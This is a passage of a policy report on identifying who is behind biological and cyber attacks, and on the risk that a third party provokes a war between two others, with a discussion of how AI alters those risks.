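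AI companies and cloud providers could help by preserving their records as soon as a government reports a serious attack and letting an agreed team search them for matches. They would not have to hand over every customer's conversations. Chinese companies might well refuse, and models run locally would leave no company records to search, but even finding no match would narrow the possibilities.

Countries such as Egypt and Ethiopia would gain the most from an outside inquiry, because neither has an intelligence service with the NSA's reach and each might distrust an accusation from a country friendly to the other. They would have to agree on the investigators before a crisis. When Pakistan offered to join a neutral investigation of the Pahalgam shooting, no standing body existed to conduct one.

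## Finding who carried out a biological attack

The United Nations has a procedure for investigating suspected biological attacks, but has not yet used it for one. Investigators would have to establish whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, whether somebody had engineered the organism, and who released it. Evidence of engineering would not prove an attack, because an engineered organism can escape by accident, and a lack of such evidence would not rule one out, because an attacker can release a natural organism.

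### Why disease is harder to trace than hacking

An infected person may have no symptoms for days or weeks. By the time doctors notice a pattern, the victims may have travelled hundreds of miles and forgotten where they ate. A hacked computer, by contrast, often keeps logs of what happened and when. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains that investigators need early samples, a clear record of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference material for comparison. Delay makes the samples and the record harder to get. Samples are also scarce, and police want to preserve them as evidence while doctors want to share them so others can develop treatments.

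The attacker is even harder to find if the disease is contagious. The first patient doctors recognise may come many infections after the release, and may be in another country, whose government controls the medical records. The organism also mutates as it spreads. If state C released an infectious disease in state A, people in B and C would probably fall ill too, so A would learn little from which countries were spared.

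Natural outbreaks are so common that officials reasonably start by assuming one. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh deliberately gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene, and the truth emerged a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused former aides. Accidents can look natural too. Lewis, Jordan and colleagues (2020) write in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* that the strain behind the 1977 influenza pandemic closely resembled strains from the 1950s, which suggests that people had somehow reintroduced it.

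Lewis and colleagues divide the evidence into context (such as a nearby laboratory or a war in progress), secret intelligence and technical forensics. They warn that the consequences could be catastrophic if a state wrongly believed another had attacked it with a disease. The slow pace of an epidemic gives some protection against this mistake. A's leaders might have to respond to a blackout the same night, but they would usually have weeks to respond to an epidemic, unless they feared a second release.

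### Whether somebody engineered the organism

Much of the research on detecting engineered organisms comes from FELIX (Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators), a program that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began in 2018. *The Quest to Identify Genetically Engineered Organisms* (Orton, 2023) describes how government laboratories sent the competing teams four rounds of 50 harmless samples, each round harder than the last. By the end, the samples included mixtures of up to ten organisms, soil, and material from a cow's gut.

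IARPA wanted tools that would catch 90 per cent of engineered organisms and wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of natural ones. The individual computer models caught between 55 and 70 per cent, according to Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not?* (2023). A combination of them caught about 72 per cent and met the target for false alarms. GUARDIAN, a detection system that Wan, Wyschogrod and colleagues (2024) tested on blinded samples, also combines several methods. *What are our genetic engineering detection capabilities?*, a biosecurity researcher's summary of FELIX, reports that at least three American government agencies received the tools but that many of the results remained unpublished. It also notes that public databases contain a lot of engineered material mislabelled as natural, so tools trained on them learn from wrong examples.

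How useful such a tool is depends on where investigators use it. If a monitoring programme screened 10,000 samples, ten of which contained an engineered organism, the combined system's error rates imply that it would find about seven of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. If experts investigating a suspicious outbreak put the probability of engineering at 50 per cent, a positive result would raise it to 99 per cent, while a negative result would lower it only to 22 per cent. These figures assume that the tool works as well on a real pathogen as it did on the test samples.

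Even a correct finding that an organism was engineered would not show that there was an attack, because laboratories around the world engineer organisms for medicine and farming, and one of these could escape. A natural genome would not rule out an attack either, since attackers can use unmodified organisms, as the Oregon poisoners did.

### Which laboratory made it

If someone did engineer the organism, its design may contain clues to who made it. Genetic engineers can usually achieve the same result in several ways, and their choices reflect their training, habits and equipment. Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, trained a neural network to recognise these habits. Their data came from Addgene, a repository where scientists deposit plasmids, small rings of DNA used to carry genes into cells.

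The network had to match each plasmid in a test set to one of 1,314 categories, made up of 1,313 individual laboratories and a single category for all those with fewer than ten plasmids. It picked the right category 70 per cent of the time and included it in its top ten guesses 85 per cent of the time. Alley and colleagues did not split plasmids derived from one another between the training and test data, so the network could not succeed just by recognising a close copy. They also adjusted the network's confidence scores to within an average of 1.6 percentage points of its accuracy.

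*Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a public competition held in 2020 using the same data. The best of the 299 teams named the right laboratory 81.9 per cent of the time, and a combination of the four winning systems reached 83.1 per cent. The combined system could also rule laboratories out. To be 99 per cent sure of including the right one, an investigator would need a list of 177 suspects, and could drop more than 1,100 others. Ruling out laboratories may do more to prevent a war over wrong blame than naming a culprit, because an accused government could point to evidence that its laboratories were unlikely sources.

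The winning systems were worse at estimating their own accuracy. For three of the four, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. The competition rewarded teams for putting the right laboratory anywhere in their top ten, so teams had little reason to get the probabilities right. A government would need accurate probabilities to weigh such a result against secret intelligence.

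These figures do not apply to an unknown state programme. Every laboratory in the test had published its designs under its own name, and a secret weapons laboratory would not be on the list. If there were an even chance that the culprit was listed, a system that is right 82 per cent of the time about listed culprits and always wrong about others would be right only 41 per cent of the time, though it might still name a culprit every time. The pooled category would help little, because it also contains only laboratories that published.

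Crook and colleagues call the Addgene problem "highly simplified" because the plasmids are broadly similar and well documented. In a real outbreak, investigators might have to work from damaged samples of a whole virus or bacterium, and the designer might have tried to imitate someone else. Lewis and colleagues think such imitation could leave traces of its own, but do not know whether the forger or the investigator would have the advantage.

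Alley and colleagues also tried to identify the country a plasmid came from. A simpler model distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones 84 per cent of the time and identified the right country among 33 others 76 per cent of the time. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics*, by Oliver Crook and two co-authors in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 2025, suggested that this approach might help trace secret laboratories, whose staff may share methods with known laboratories nearby. But accuracy was lower for countries with few plasmids in the data, so a secretive state would be among the hardest to identify. A scientist who trained in B and now worked for C might also use B's methods, so the model's answer would be the wrong country.

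Work since then has improved the tools more than it has extended them to new kinds of genetic material. *PlasmidGPT* (2026) describes a model that achieved the best results so far at identifying the laboratory a plasmid came from, but it was trained only on plasmids, more than 153,000 of them. The *Bulletin* article estimates that a good system for viral vectors, the disabled viruses that researchers use to deliver genes, would need ten to a hundred times the roughly one thousand examples that Addgene holds. It also calls for data from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Such a collection would itself be a security risk, so governments would probably have to run it.

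Another approach is to mark DNA sequences when an AI model generates them. In *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) added a hidden statistical pattern to the output of two models. Their detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, and they estimate that it would wrongly flag fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary sequences. Such marks could help trace an accident or a careless user, but a state that ran its own model for a weapons programme would have no reason to add them.

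### Blame in past cases

Investigators of the best-known disputes had none of these tools, and better genetics would not have settled most of these cases. In February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping insects infected with disease. They had some reason for suspicion, since the United States had a biological weapons programme and had protected Japanese scientists who had used germ weapons in China. Captured American airmen confessed but recanted after they went home. An international commission led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham endorsed the charge, relying heavily on evidence that Chinese officials supplied.

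The United States asked for a Red Cross inquiry, but China and North Korea refused, and the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal in the Security Council. Soviet documents that surfaced in 1998 describe the accusation as fictitious, though a few writers still doubt them because they are handwritten copies. A former head of the Chinese army's medical service in Korea also called the affair a false alarm in a memoir published in 2013, but China has never withdrawn the accusation.

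In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a nearby military laboratory, and the US government raised the matter publicly in 1980, but several prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Attribution therefore took about thirteen to fifteen years, not the nearly twenty that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report. Investigators could still trace the source from the victims' locations years later because anthrax rarely passes between people, whereas a contagious disease would have blurred the pattern within weeks.

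Meselson was also prominent in the "yellow rain" dispute. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Laos and Cambodia, where refugees had described a yellow substance falling from the sky before people became ill. The physical evidence Haig cited came from a single sample of leaf and stem. British scientists and US Army chemists later failed to find the toxins in most of the samples they tested. Meselson and colleagues found that the yellow spots were largely pollen and argued that they were wild honeybee droppings. UN experts could not enter the areas of the alleged attacks, and their 1982 report was inconclusive. The United States has not withdrawn the accusation, and some researchers still believe that attacks of some kind took place.

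In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters contained Islamist slogans and were dated September 11, which led people to suspect a foreign attacker. In late October ABC News, citing unnamed sources, reported that the powder contained an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme. The White House disputed this, and further tests found no such additive. American laboratories used the same strain of anthrax.

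The FBI then spent years investigating an American scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government eventually cleared and paid millions of dollars. In 2008 it named another, the army researcher Bruce Ivins, who had died by suicide as prosecutors prepared charges. In 2011 a National Academies panel found the genetic evidence consistent with an origin in a flask that Ivins controlled, but concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Alley and colleagues put the cost of the investigation at $100 million and the cost of decoding the anthrax genome satisfactorily at $500,000 at the time. Decoding costs far less now, but better decoding would at most have identified the flask, to which many people had access.

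The 2001 anthrax letters also show how an unsolved attack can add to the case for war without a formal accusation. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the Security Council of the letters while arguing that Iraq was hiding anthrax. He did not say Iraq had sent them, and Iraq turned out to have no anthrax stockpile.

In all four cases, suspicion fell early on an existing enemy. That suspicion was right about Sverdlovsk and wrong in 1952 and 2001. In 1981, Haig spoke with much more confidence than the evidence justified. Like investigators of a blackout, governments start with a belief about who is likely to be guilty, and biological evidence often comes too late or is too weak to change it. These cases are famous partly because people disputed them, so investigators probably fail less often than the cases suggest.

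The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute more than six years after the disease appeared. Many scientists think the virus passed to people from animals, probably at a market in Wuhan, citing the cluster of early cases there. Others think a research accident is more likely, citing work on related viruses at laboratories in the city. American intelligence agencies have split between these explanations, mostly with low confidence, but agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. Investigators still lack early data and samples that only China could supply. Officials traded accusations anyway, and in March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan.

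### What American investigators could do now

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues reviewed American capabilities in August 2026 and judged none of them adequate.

| Capability | Status |
|---|---|
| Quickly detecting known pathogens in people, animals, plants and the environment | Exists in fragments, with too little money |
| Recognising that a laboratory or an AI model created an organism | Early research |
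| Noticing unusual signatures that match no known pathogen | Does not exist |
| Combining health, farming, police and intelligence data quickly and securely | Does not exist |
| Getting data and samples through partners abroad | Deteriorating rapidly |

They credit FELIX with pioneering the matching of organisms to laboratories, although IARPA's own summary, *FELIX*, describes only the detection of engineering. They want Congress to make the programme a permanent service, with a library of engineering signatures from laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. They say that detection methods designed for known pathogens cannot currently identify organisms designed to evade them, and that it is unclear whether AI will also help designers hide their identity.

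Tracing a biological attack depends on money and organisation as much as science. Health officials need records of ordinary diseases to recognise an unusual one. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants that paid for disease monitoring and laboratories. A court restored the funds for 23 states and the District of Columbia while their lawsuit continues. The United States has also left the World Health Organization and withdrawn many of its health staff from other countries. Its 2022 biodefence strategy set a goal of characterising a threat within a week of obtaining a suitable sample, but a government with fewer partners abroad may wait much longer for the sample.

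These problems affect the country with perhaps the greatest resources for such work. Most states would depend on foreign laboratories, and if the accusation came from the government of one of those laboratories, the accused could easily dismiss the findings as biased. The Federation of American Scientists' *Microbial Forensic Science and International Relations* (2014) found that foreign audiences may question the science as a way of questioning the American response as a whole. It concluded that improving the process that produces the evidence matters at least as much as improving the science, and that whoever presents the evidence must also be credible.

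### The UN Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism is meant to provide such a messenger. The General Assembly established it in 1987 to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons, has no inspectors of its own. *Strengthening the United Nations Secretary-General's Mechanism to an alleged use of bioweapons* (Appelt, Rohleder et al., 2021) explains how an investigation would work. A member state requests one, and the Secretary-General decides whether to launch it. Experts nominated by member states visit the site, take samples and send them to laboratories also nominated by member states. The experts then report to the Secretary-General.

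Before 2017 the UN knew little about what the nominated laboratories could do. Germany then began a series of exercises in which a fictional State A accuses State B of an attack, and laboratories receive samples of food, soil or patients' fluids to analyse. The results varied, especially when laboratories had to detect genetic changes. Appelt and colleagues, some of whom work at the German institute behind the exercises, want common methods and openly available reference databases. They also warn that a laboratory can reach a false answer from a good sequence if it uses a badly checked database for comparison.

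According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the UN has used the mechanism three times, always for chemical weapons. They probably mean Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and Syria in 2013, which leaves out the UN's missions during the Iran-Iraq War. In Syria, the UN team had a mandate to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who had. It also needed the Syrian government's permission to enter, as UN experts had needed permission from Laos in the yellow rain dispute.

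Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add that the mechanism lacks permanent technical staff for a quick biological investigation, and that it is designed mainly for events that look deliberate rather than outbreaks of unknown origin. A government that suspected an attack would therefore have to make something close to an accusation before neutral experts could help it find out whether an attack had happened. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend extending the mechanism to unexplained outbreaks, so that a government could ask for help without naming an enemy.

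Politics can block an inquiry even when a procedure for one exists. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to set up an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments considered the charge baseless, but Russia could still complain that the country it had accused had voted against the inquiry.

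### Deterring an attack

Lewis and colleagues argue that better attribution would deter attackers by raising their risk of discovery. Even an attacker who expected to evade the forensic tools would have to go to more trouble and still run some risk. Forensics also alarms rivals less than much other biodefence work, because it has little offensive use. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues agree that attribution can deter, and add that governments should advertise their abilities so that no attacker can be confident of staying hidden. They do not discuss a drawback of advertising, which is that a government that has boasted of its forensics may find it harder to admit in a crisis that it does not know who is responsible.

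Their broader argument is that threats of punishment are no longer enough. They want the United States to deter attacks through resilience, which means detecting outbreaks early, treating people quickly and recovering well enough that an attacker gains little. A simple comparison shows how this works with attribution. A calculating attacker goes ahead if

gain from the attack > chance of being identified × cost of punishment

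Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if identified and punished. An 8 per cent chance of identification is too low to deter the attack, because the expected loss is only 8. If the target's resilience halves the gain to 5, the same 8 per cent is enough. Resilience therefore makes weak forensics more useful, and when the chance of identification is close to zero, deterrence has to come almost entirely from resilience.

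Some attackers would not make this comparison. Lewis and colleagues point out that attribution does little to deter people who want to claim responsibility, and James Fearon expects more small groups to gain access to such weapons. Resilience would still limit the deaths these groups could cause, though it might not discourage them from trying. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) argue in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that convincing attackers they will fail is important but insufficient by itself, because states can hide weapons work inside legitimate research and an attack's effects may be delayed or ambiguous.

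There is a stronger case for resilience than for better forensics as a way to reduce the risk of war through misplaced blame. Better forensics helps only if other governments believe the evidence and it arrives before leaders act. A country that can test, treat and vaccinate its people quickly has less reason to fear a second release, so its leaders can more safely wait for the evidence. It would be equally prepared if the outbreak turned out to be natural, as most are.

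## Whether a third party can start a war between two others

A country that can wait for evidence is also harder to trick into fighting the wrong opponent. Strategists began to worry about such tricks in the late 1950s, as part of the "Nth country problem". One fear was that a new nuclear state would secretly attack one superpower, which would then retaliate against the other. By early 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons, and nobody knew how many others would follow. In a presidential debate that October, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964.

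*A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) treats the idea formally. The term "catalytic" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being changed itself. *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018) reports that Americans who spoke of a "small" catalytic state had China in mind. China would suffer least from a war between the superpowers and would gain power relative to both.

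In the 1960 special issue of *Daedalus* on arms control, Herman Kahn ranked catalytic war, in which a third party starts a war between two others, as the least likely of five ways a nuclear war might begin. He thought accidents, brinkmanship, deliberate calculation and the growth of a smaller conflict were all more likely. An "ambitious" state might hope to move up two places among world powers by getting the top two to destroy each other, but Kahn doubted that any government would take the risk.

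Kahn took the threat from a "desperate" state more seriously. If India were losing a war with China, it might use any available method to get the United States to attack China. China, if hard pressed over Taiwan, might tell Moscow that it was going to strike the United States the next day, and that the Americans would retaliate against the Soviet Union whatever Moscow did. The second plan needs no deception. He also suggested defining catalytic war more broadly, as any use of military or diplomatic power to draw larger states into a conflict. By that definition, Serbia and Austria started a catalytic war in 1914.

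### Why the plan looked unworkable

In 1960, a state trying to provoke a war between two others needed a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it, perhaps over thousands of miles, and few states had either. It also had to hide where the weapon came from. Radar can trace a missile's path back towards its launch site, and by the early 1970s American satellites could detect the launch. A submarine's missile or a smuggled bomb would be harder to trace, but only a handful of navies had missile submarines. Hayes adds that the superpowers soon worried less that China would try this, because they could devastate it in return.

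The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, focused on the victim's decision. He started with novels because they described how an accidental war might start in more detail than analysts had. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, somebody bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against the Soviet Union. Schelling objected that accidents and mischief lead to war only if somebody decides to fight, so he asked why a government would decide before finding out what had happened.

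His answer was that it might see a great advantage in striking first. Suppose a nuclear state would suffer damage of 100 if its rival struck first, but only 40 if it struck first itself. Waiting costs nothing if the rival was not going to attack. The state does better by striking when

chance that the rival is about to attack > damage if it strikes first / damage if the rival does

In this example, the state strikes first if it puts the chance that its rival will attack above 0.4. An unexplained explosion that raises its estimate from 0.05 to 0.6 therefore leads to war. Suppose instead that the rival's missiles are in submarines and hardened silos, so that striking first would reduce the damage only from 100 to 90. The threshold rises to 0.9, and the same explosion does not lead to war. Secure forces also lower the estimate itself, because the rival can make the same calculation and has less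 reason to fear a hasty attack.

Schelling concluded from this that faster warning competes for money with forces that can survive without it. A government that depends on warning has to choose within minutes between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of its ability to retaliate. He also concluded that disarmament could make accidental war more likely if it left each side with too few weapons to feel safe. He suggested that after an accident or a third party's mischief, the superpowers might reassure each other that neither was treating it as an attack. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion.

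A more recent accident went as Schelling would have hoped. On 9 March 2022 India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, although India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. This was an easy case because nobody was hurt and the two countries were not in a crisis. Kahn described a much harder one, in which an American submarine accidentally fires missiles at the United States. The Soviet Union sees the explosions and fears that the Americans will blame it, while the Americans know the truth but fear that the Soviets will attack before hearing it.

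### Drawing in a patron

Since the Cold War, "catalytic" has acquired a second meaning. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang uses it for a small nuclear state that threatens to reveal or prepare its weapons so that a patron, usually the United States, will intervene. The patron knows which state is pressuring it. Narang's main examples are South Africa, Israel and Pakistan, and historians dispute the evidence for all three.

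South Africa's strategy is the most clearly stated. President F. W. de Klerk said in 1993 that, if the situation in southern Africa had deteriorated seriously, the government would have told one or more major powers about its bombs in confidence to persuade them to intervene. If that failed, it planned to reveal the weapons publicly or test one. But much of the evidence comes from officials who described the plan after the programme had ended, and some historians think that scientists and the state arms company pushed the programme ahead before it had a clear military purpose. The government never tried the plan in a crisis. US support was also doubtful, since Congress had imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986.

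The Israeli case rests on a few days in October 1973, after Egypt and Syria had broken through Israel's lines. *Time* reported in 1976 that Israel had assembled 13 nuclear bombs, and the journalist Seymour Hersh later wrote that Israel had used them to blackmail Washington into an emergency airlift of arms. The historian Avner Cohen published an interview with an Israeli official who remembered Prime Minister Golda Meir rejecting a proposal to prepare a nuclear demonstration. A 2013 study that Cohen co-wrote concluded that Israel had probably taken some precautions with its nuclear forces, and that American intelligence had noticed, but found little support for the blackmail claim. The Soviet Union was already flying arms to Egypt and Syria, which gave President Nixon another reason for the airlift.

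In Pakistan's case, the dispute is about the spring of 1990, when an uprising in Kashmir led to fears of another war with India. President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both capitals in May. Hersh reported that Pakistan had prepared aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, but American diplomats who had served in the region disputed this. Narang thinks Pakistan was signalling to Washington. That October the United States cut off most aid because Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no bomb. Pakistan later switched to threatening to use nuclear weapons itself if India invaded, which makes sense if it had stopped trusting the United States.

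A patron drawn in this way often wants to stop the war, as when Gates urged both governments to step back. But its involvement can widen a conflict, as the American nuclear alert later in the 1973 war showed. A small state could try the same approach with AI, for example by threatening to attack its enemy's power grid unless its patron helped. The threat would probably be weaker than a nuclear one, because the patron could not be sure that the attack would work. If the patron also supplied the model or the chips, it might cut them off in response.

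### Johnson's case for taking it seriously again

Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that AI has made the original idea plausible. He extends Kobe's definition to faked attacks, so a provoker without a bomb now need only make one nuclear state believe that another is about to strike. Johnson writes mainly about terrorists, criminals and groups working for states, who might not be deterred by the risk that worried a small government in 1960. He sets aside their motives and focuses on their means.

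Johnson identifies four conditions that would help a third party provoke a war: commanders receive more data than they can check, nuclear warning and command systems are becoming more automated, convincing fakes are getting easier to make, and there are more nuclear rivalries to exploit. He notes that operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack. An intruder might also deceive both sides at once, making each think the other had attacked it.

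His best-known example is a real incident from December 2016, when a website called AWD News published a story that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious.

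The episode shows that a senior minister of a nuclear state may respond in public before making a simple check, but not that his government would have gone to war. Israel and Pakistan are about 2,000 miles apart and were not in a crisis, and neither is known to have moved any forces. The fake was also an ordinary written article, so it is not evidence about AI. A better fake has since appeared during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when a doctored video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Some Indian news outlets repeated it, but neither government is known to have acted on it.

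The rest of Johnson's case is four fictional scenarios. In one, somebody floods social media with false satellite images of a state's mobile nuclear launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first. In another, a state hires hackers to plant a fake video of a rival's generals planning an attack. The other two involve a false-flag cyberattack and a swarm of small drones that a militia sends over a border. In each, Johnson assumes that the two nuclear states are already in a crisis and that the technology works. The scenarios show how a plot might succeed, but they do not help estimate how often one would.

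The shorter Modern War Institute version, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, acknowledges that the plot with the false images could fail. Software might expose the forgery, or the state with the launchers might reassure its rival through private channels. A nuclear state also has its own satellites or an ally's, and would presumably look at the launchers before attacking them. Pakistan and North Korea have fewer ways to check than the United States does, so the danger is probably greatest among the smaller nuclear powers.

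### A spy mistaken for an attacker

In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes how a third party could push two states toward nuclear war without intending to. The two are fighting a conventional war when one finds an intruder in computers connected with its nuclear forces. The intruder may only be collecting information, but software that copies files can often be used to disable the same machine, and the victim may be unable to tell quickly which the intruder intends. If the victim fears losing its ability to retaliate, it may feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it still can.

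Acton points out that a state could blame its opponent for a third party's operation. If the United States were fighting China and found foreign software in the ground stations of its early-warning satellites, it would naturally suspect China. But the software might be Russian and have been there for years. Russia would not have wanted to provoke anyone and might not know that the Americans had found it.

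Some military systems make the mistake more likely because they serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect launches of both conventional and nuclear missiles. An opponent could have a good reason to attack such a system in a conventional war, so the victim could not rule out that it had. Acton proposes that states restrain their own operations against nuclear command systems and try to agree on rules. Such rules would be hard to verify because a government cannot prove that it has no software in someone else's network.

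### Which steps AI changes

To start a war between two others by deliberate provocation, a third party must want the war and have the means to provoke it. It must also stay hidden, and the victim must blame the intended target and retaliate before learning the truth. All of these conditions must be met, so a large change in the likelihood of one may have little effect on the risk of war if another remains very unlikely.

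AI has most changed the means available to a third party that wants to provoke a war. In 1960 a provoker needed a nuclear weapon, but now the best models can break into a well-defended office network for a few hundred dollars. No public test shows that they can break into a nuclear command system, which is a much harder target. A provoker might not need to do that, since causing a blackout during a crisis could be enough to start a conventional war. As more states get powerful AI, there are also more possible provokers, though few would have a reason to try.

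Motives have changed much less. States have occasionally wanted to involve others in their quarrels. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had a group of Egyptian Jews plant firebombs in American libraries and other civilian sites in Egypt. It hoped others would take the blame and the disorder would persuade Britain to keep its troops at the Suez Canal. AI could add a new motive, because a state that was falling behind might benefit if the two leading states wrecked each other's data centres. If both leading states already expected sabotage, as the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes, the third state would not have to do much to make one suspect the other.

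The longer investigators have, the harder it is for a provoker to hide. A provoker has to mislead the victim for only a few days to start a war, and AI can help by imitating another group's tools and writing new ones. Escaping punishment means staying hidden for years despite defectors, foreign spies and forensic experts. AI agents may make this harder by keeping detailed records of what they did.

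Whether a victim believes a forged attack often depends more on the crisis it is in than on the quality of the forgery. On 26 June 1941, four days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, unidentified aircraft bombed the Hungarian city of Kassa, now Košice in Slovakia. Hungary blamed the Soviet Union and went to war with it the next day. Historians still disagree about whose aircraft they were. A Hungarian officer at the local airfield reported that they were German, but the prime minister suppressed the report. Hungary's leaders were already under pressure to join Germany's war, so having an excuse may have mattered more than any false belief about who attacked. Neither better forgeries nor better forensics would change the risk of war much in such a case.

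AI could make states more likely to retaliate before checking. An automated system might act before anyone could check, though presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI might also make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. In the earlier example, that would lower the threshold from 0.9 back towards 0.4, and a provocation that would have failed might then succeed. Fearon argues that nuclear states can hide their weapons in new ways, which suggests that this change would be limited or temporary. But if it did happen, it would matter more than better fakes, because it would make every false alarm more dangerous, including accidental ones.

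### What the provoker risks

The Israeli operation of 1954 went wrong when a firebomb ignited in one agent's pocket. Egypt arrested the group and hanged two of its members, Israel's defence minister resigned, and Britain agreed to leave the canal anyway. A small state caught trying to start a nuclear war could expect far worse. Johnson accepts that, by the older reasoning, discovery would almost certainly mean the destruction of its government.

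A provoker can also suffer if its plan works, because a country near a nuclear war would face fallout, refugees and the collapse of its trade. Suppose an ambitious state would gain 100 from a war between two rivals but lose 40 from this damage, and a provocation has a 5 per cent chance of starting the war. The expected gain is 5 per cent of 60, or 3. If the state would lose 100 by being discovered, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 3 per cent. A desperate state that is already losing a war might lose only another 10 if discovered, so it could accept a chance of up to 30 per cent.

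These invented figures support Kahn's view that the desperate state is more dangerous. They also suggest that AI would have to improve concealment enormously before the plan attracted an ambitious state. A cyberattack might bring a milder punishment than an anonymous nuclear strike, but it would also be less likely to start the war. If the ambitious state would lose only 20 by being discovered and the chance of success fell to 0.5 per cent, the expected gain would be 0.3, and the plan would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were below 1.5 per cent. A terrorist group with no territory to lose might not make this calculation. Hayes therefore considers terrorism the cause of inadvertent nuclear war that governments are least able to control directly.

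A government that only wants to read another's files, like the spy in Acton's scenario, also has no reason to weigh the risk of a nuclear war between two others. Espionage is also far more common than attempts to start wars. For both reasons, an unintended catalytic war is more plausible than a plotted one. The spread of AI would probably increase this danger, because more states would be able to spy on nuclear-related networks, and investigators who found software there during a crisis would have more possible owners to consider.

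## How governments respond when blame is uncertain

No government is known to have gone to war over a cyberattack, and most do not retaliate with one of their own. Valeriano and Maness, in *Avoiding Escalation in Cyberspace*, report that 78 per cent of the incidents in their early data on rival states drew no counterstrike. Another 15 per cent drew a cyber response, which was more severe than the original attack in only two cases, and 6 per cent drew what they call a conventional response.

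A later version of the data covers 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, 89 of them, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. In 54 of those cases the response was minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the other 35 involved American counter-attacks on Russian or Chinese hackers who had intruded repeatedly. In both versions, states seldom escalated, but the share of operations that drew a response is twice as high in the later one. That share therefore probably depends a good deal on which incidents researchers include and how long after each one they count responses.

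Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, found only two cases in which a state had responded to hacking with force, both against non-state groups: American drone strikes against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019.

They attribute this restraint largely to the limits of the tools governments have for retaliating. A government that wants to retaliate forcefully may not have access to the right network when it needs it. Its attack may also do less damage than it hoped, because malware often works only on particular systems. WannaCry, a North Korean program that struck hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, had no effect on those with up-to-date versions of Windows. The attacker may also expose secret methods or lose a source of intelligence. Bombing a country would usually be out of proportion to the harm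 its hackers have done.

The harm from cyberattacks has so far been limited. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a newer version of the data with 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 61 per cent were espionage and 10.7 per cent were attempts to damage or destroy systems. None scored above six on a ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass death. In 2022, Albania came unusually close to treating a cyberattack as an act of war when it considered invoking NATO's mutual-defence clause after Iranian hackers attacked government systems. It investigated for almost eight weeks, then expelled Iran's diplomats.

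Researchers can include an incident between two states in these data only if somebody has publicly identified the attacker, so the data measure restraint towards a known suspect. Doubt about who attacked might make a government more cautious, or it might lead the government to blame its usual enemy. Counting attributed incidents can't show which response is more common.

### Surveys and war games

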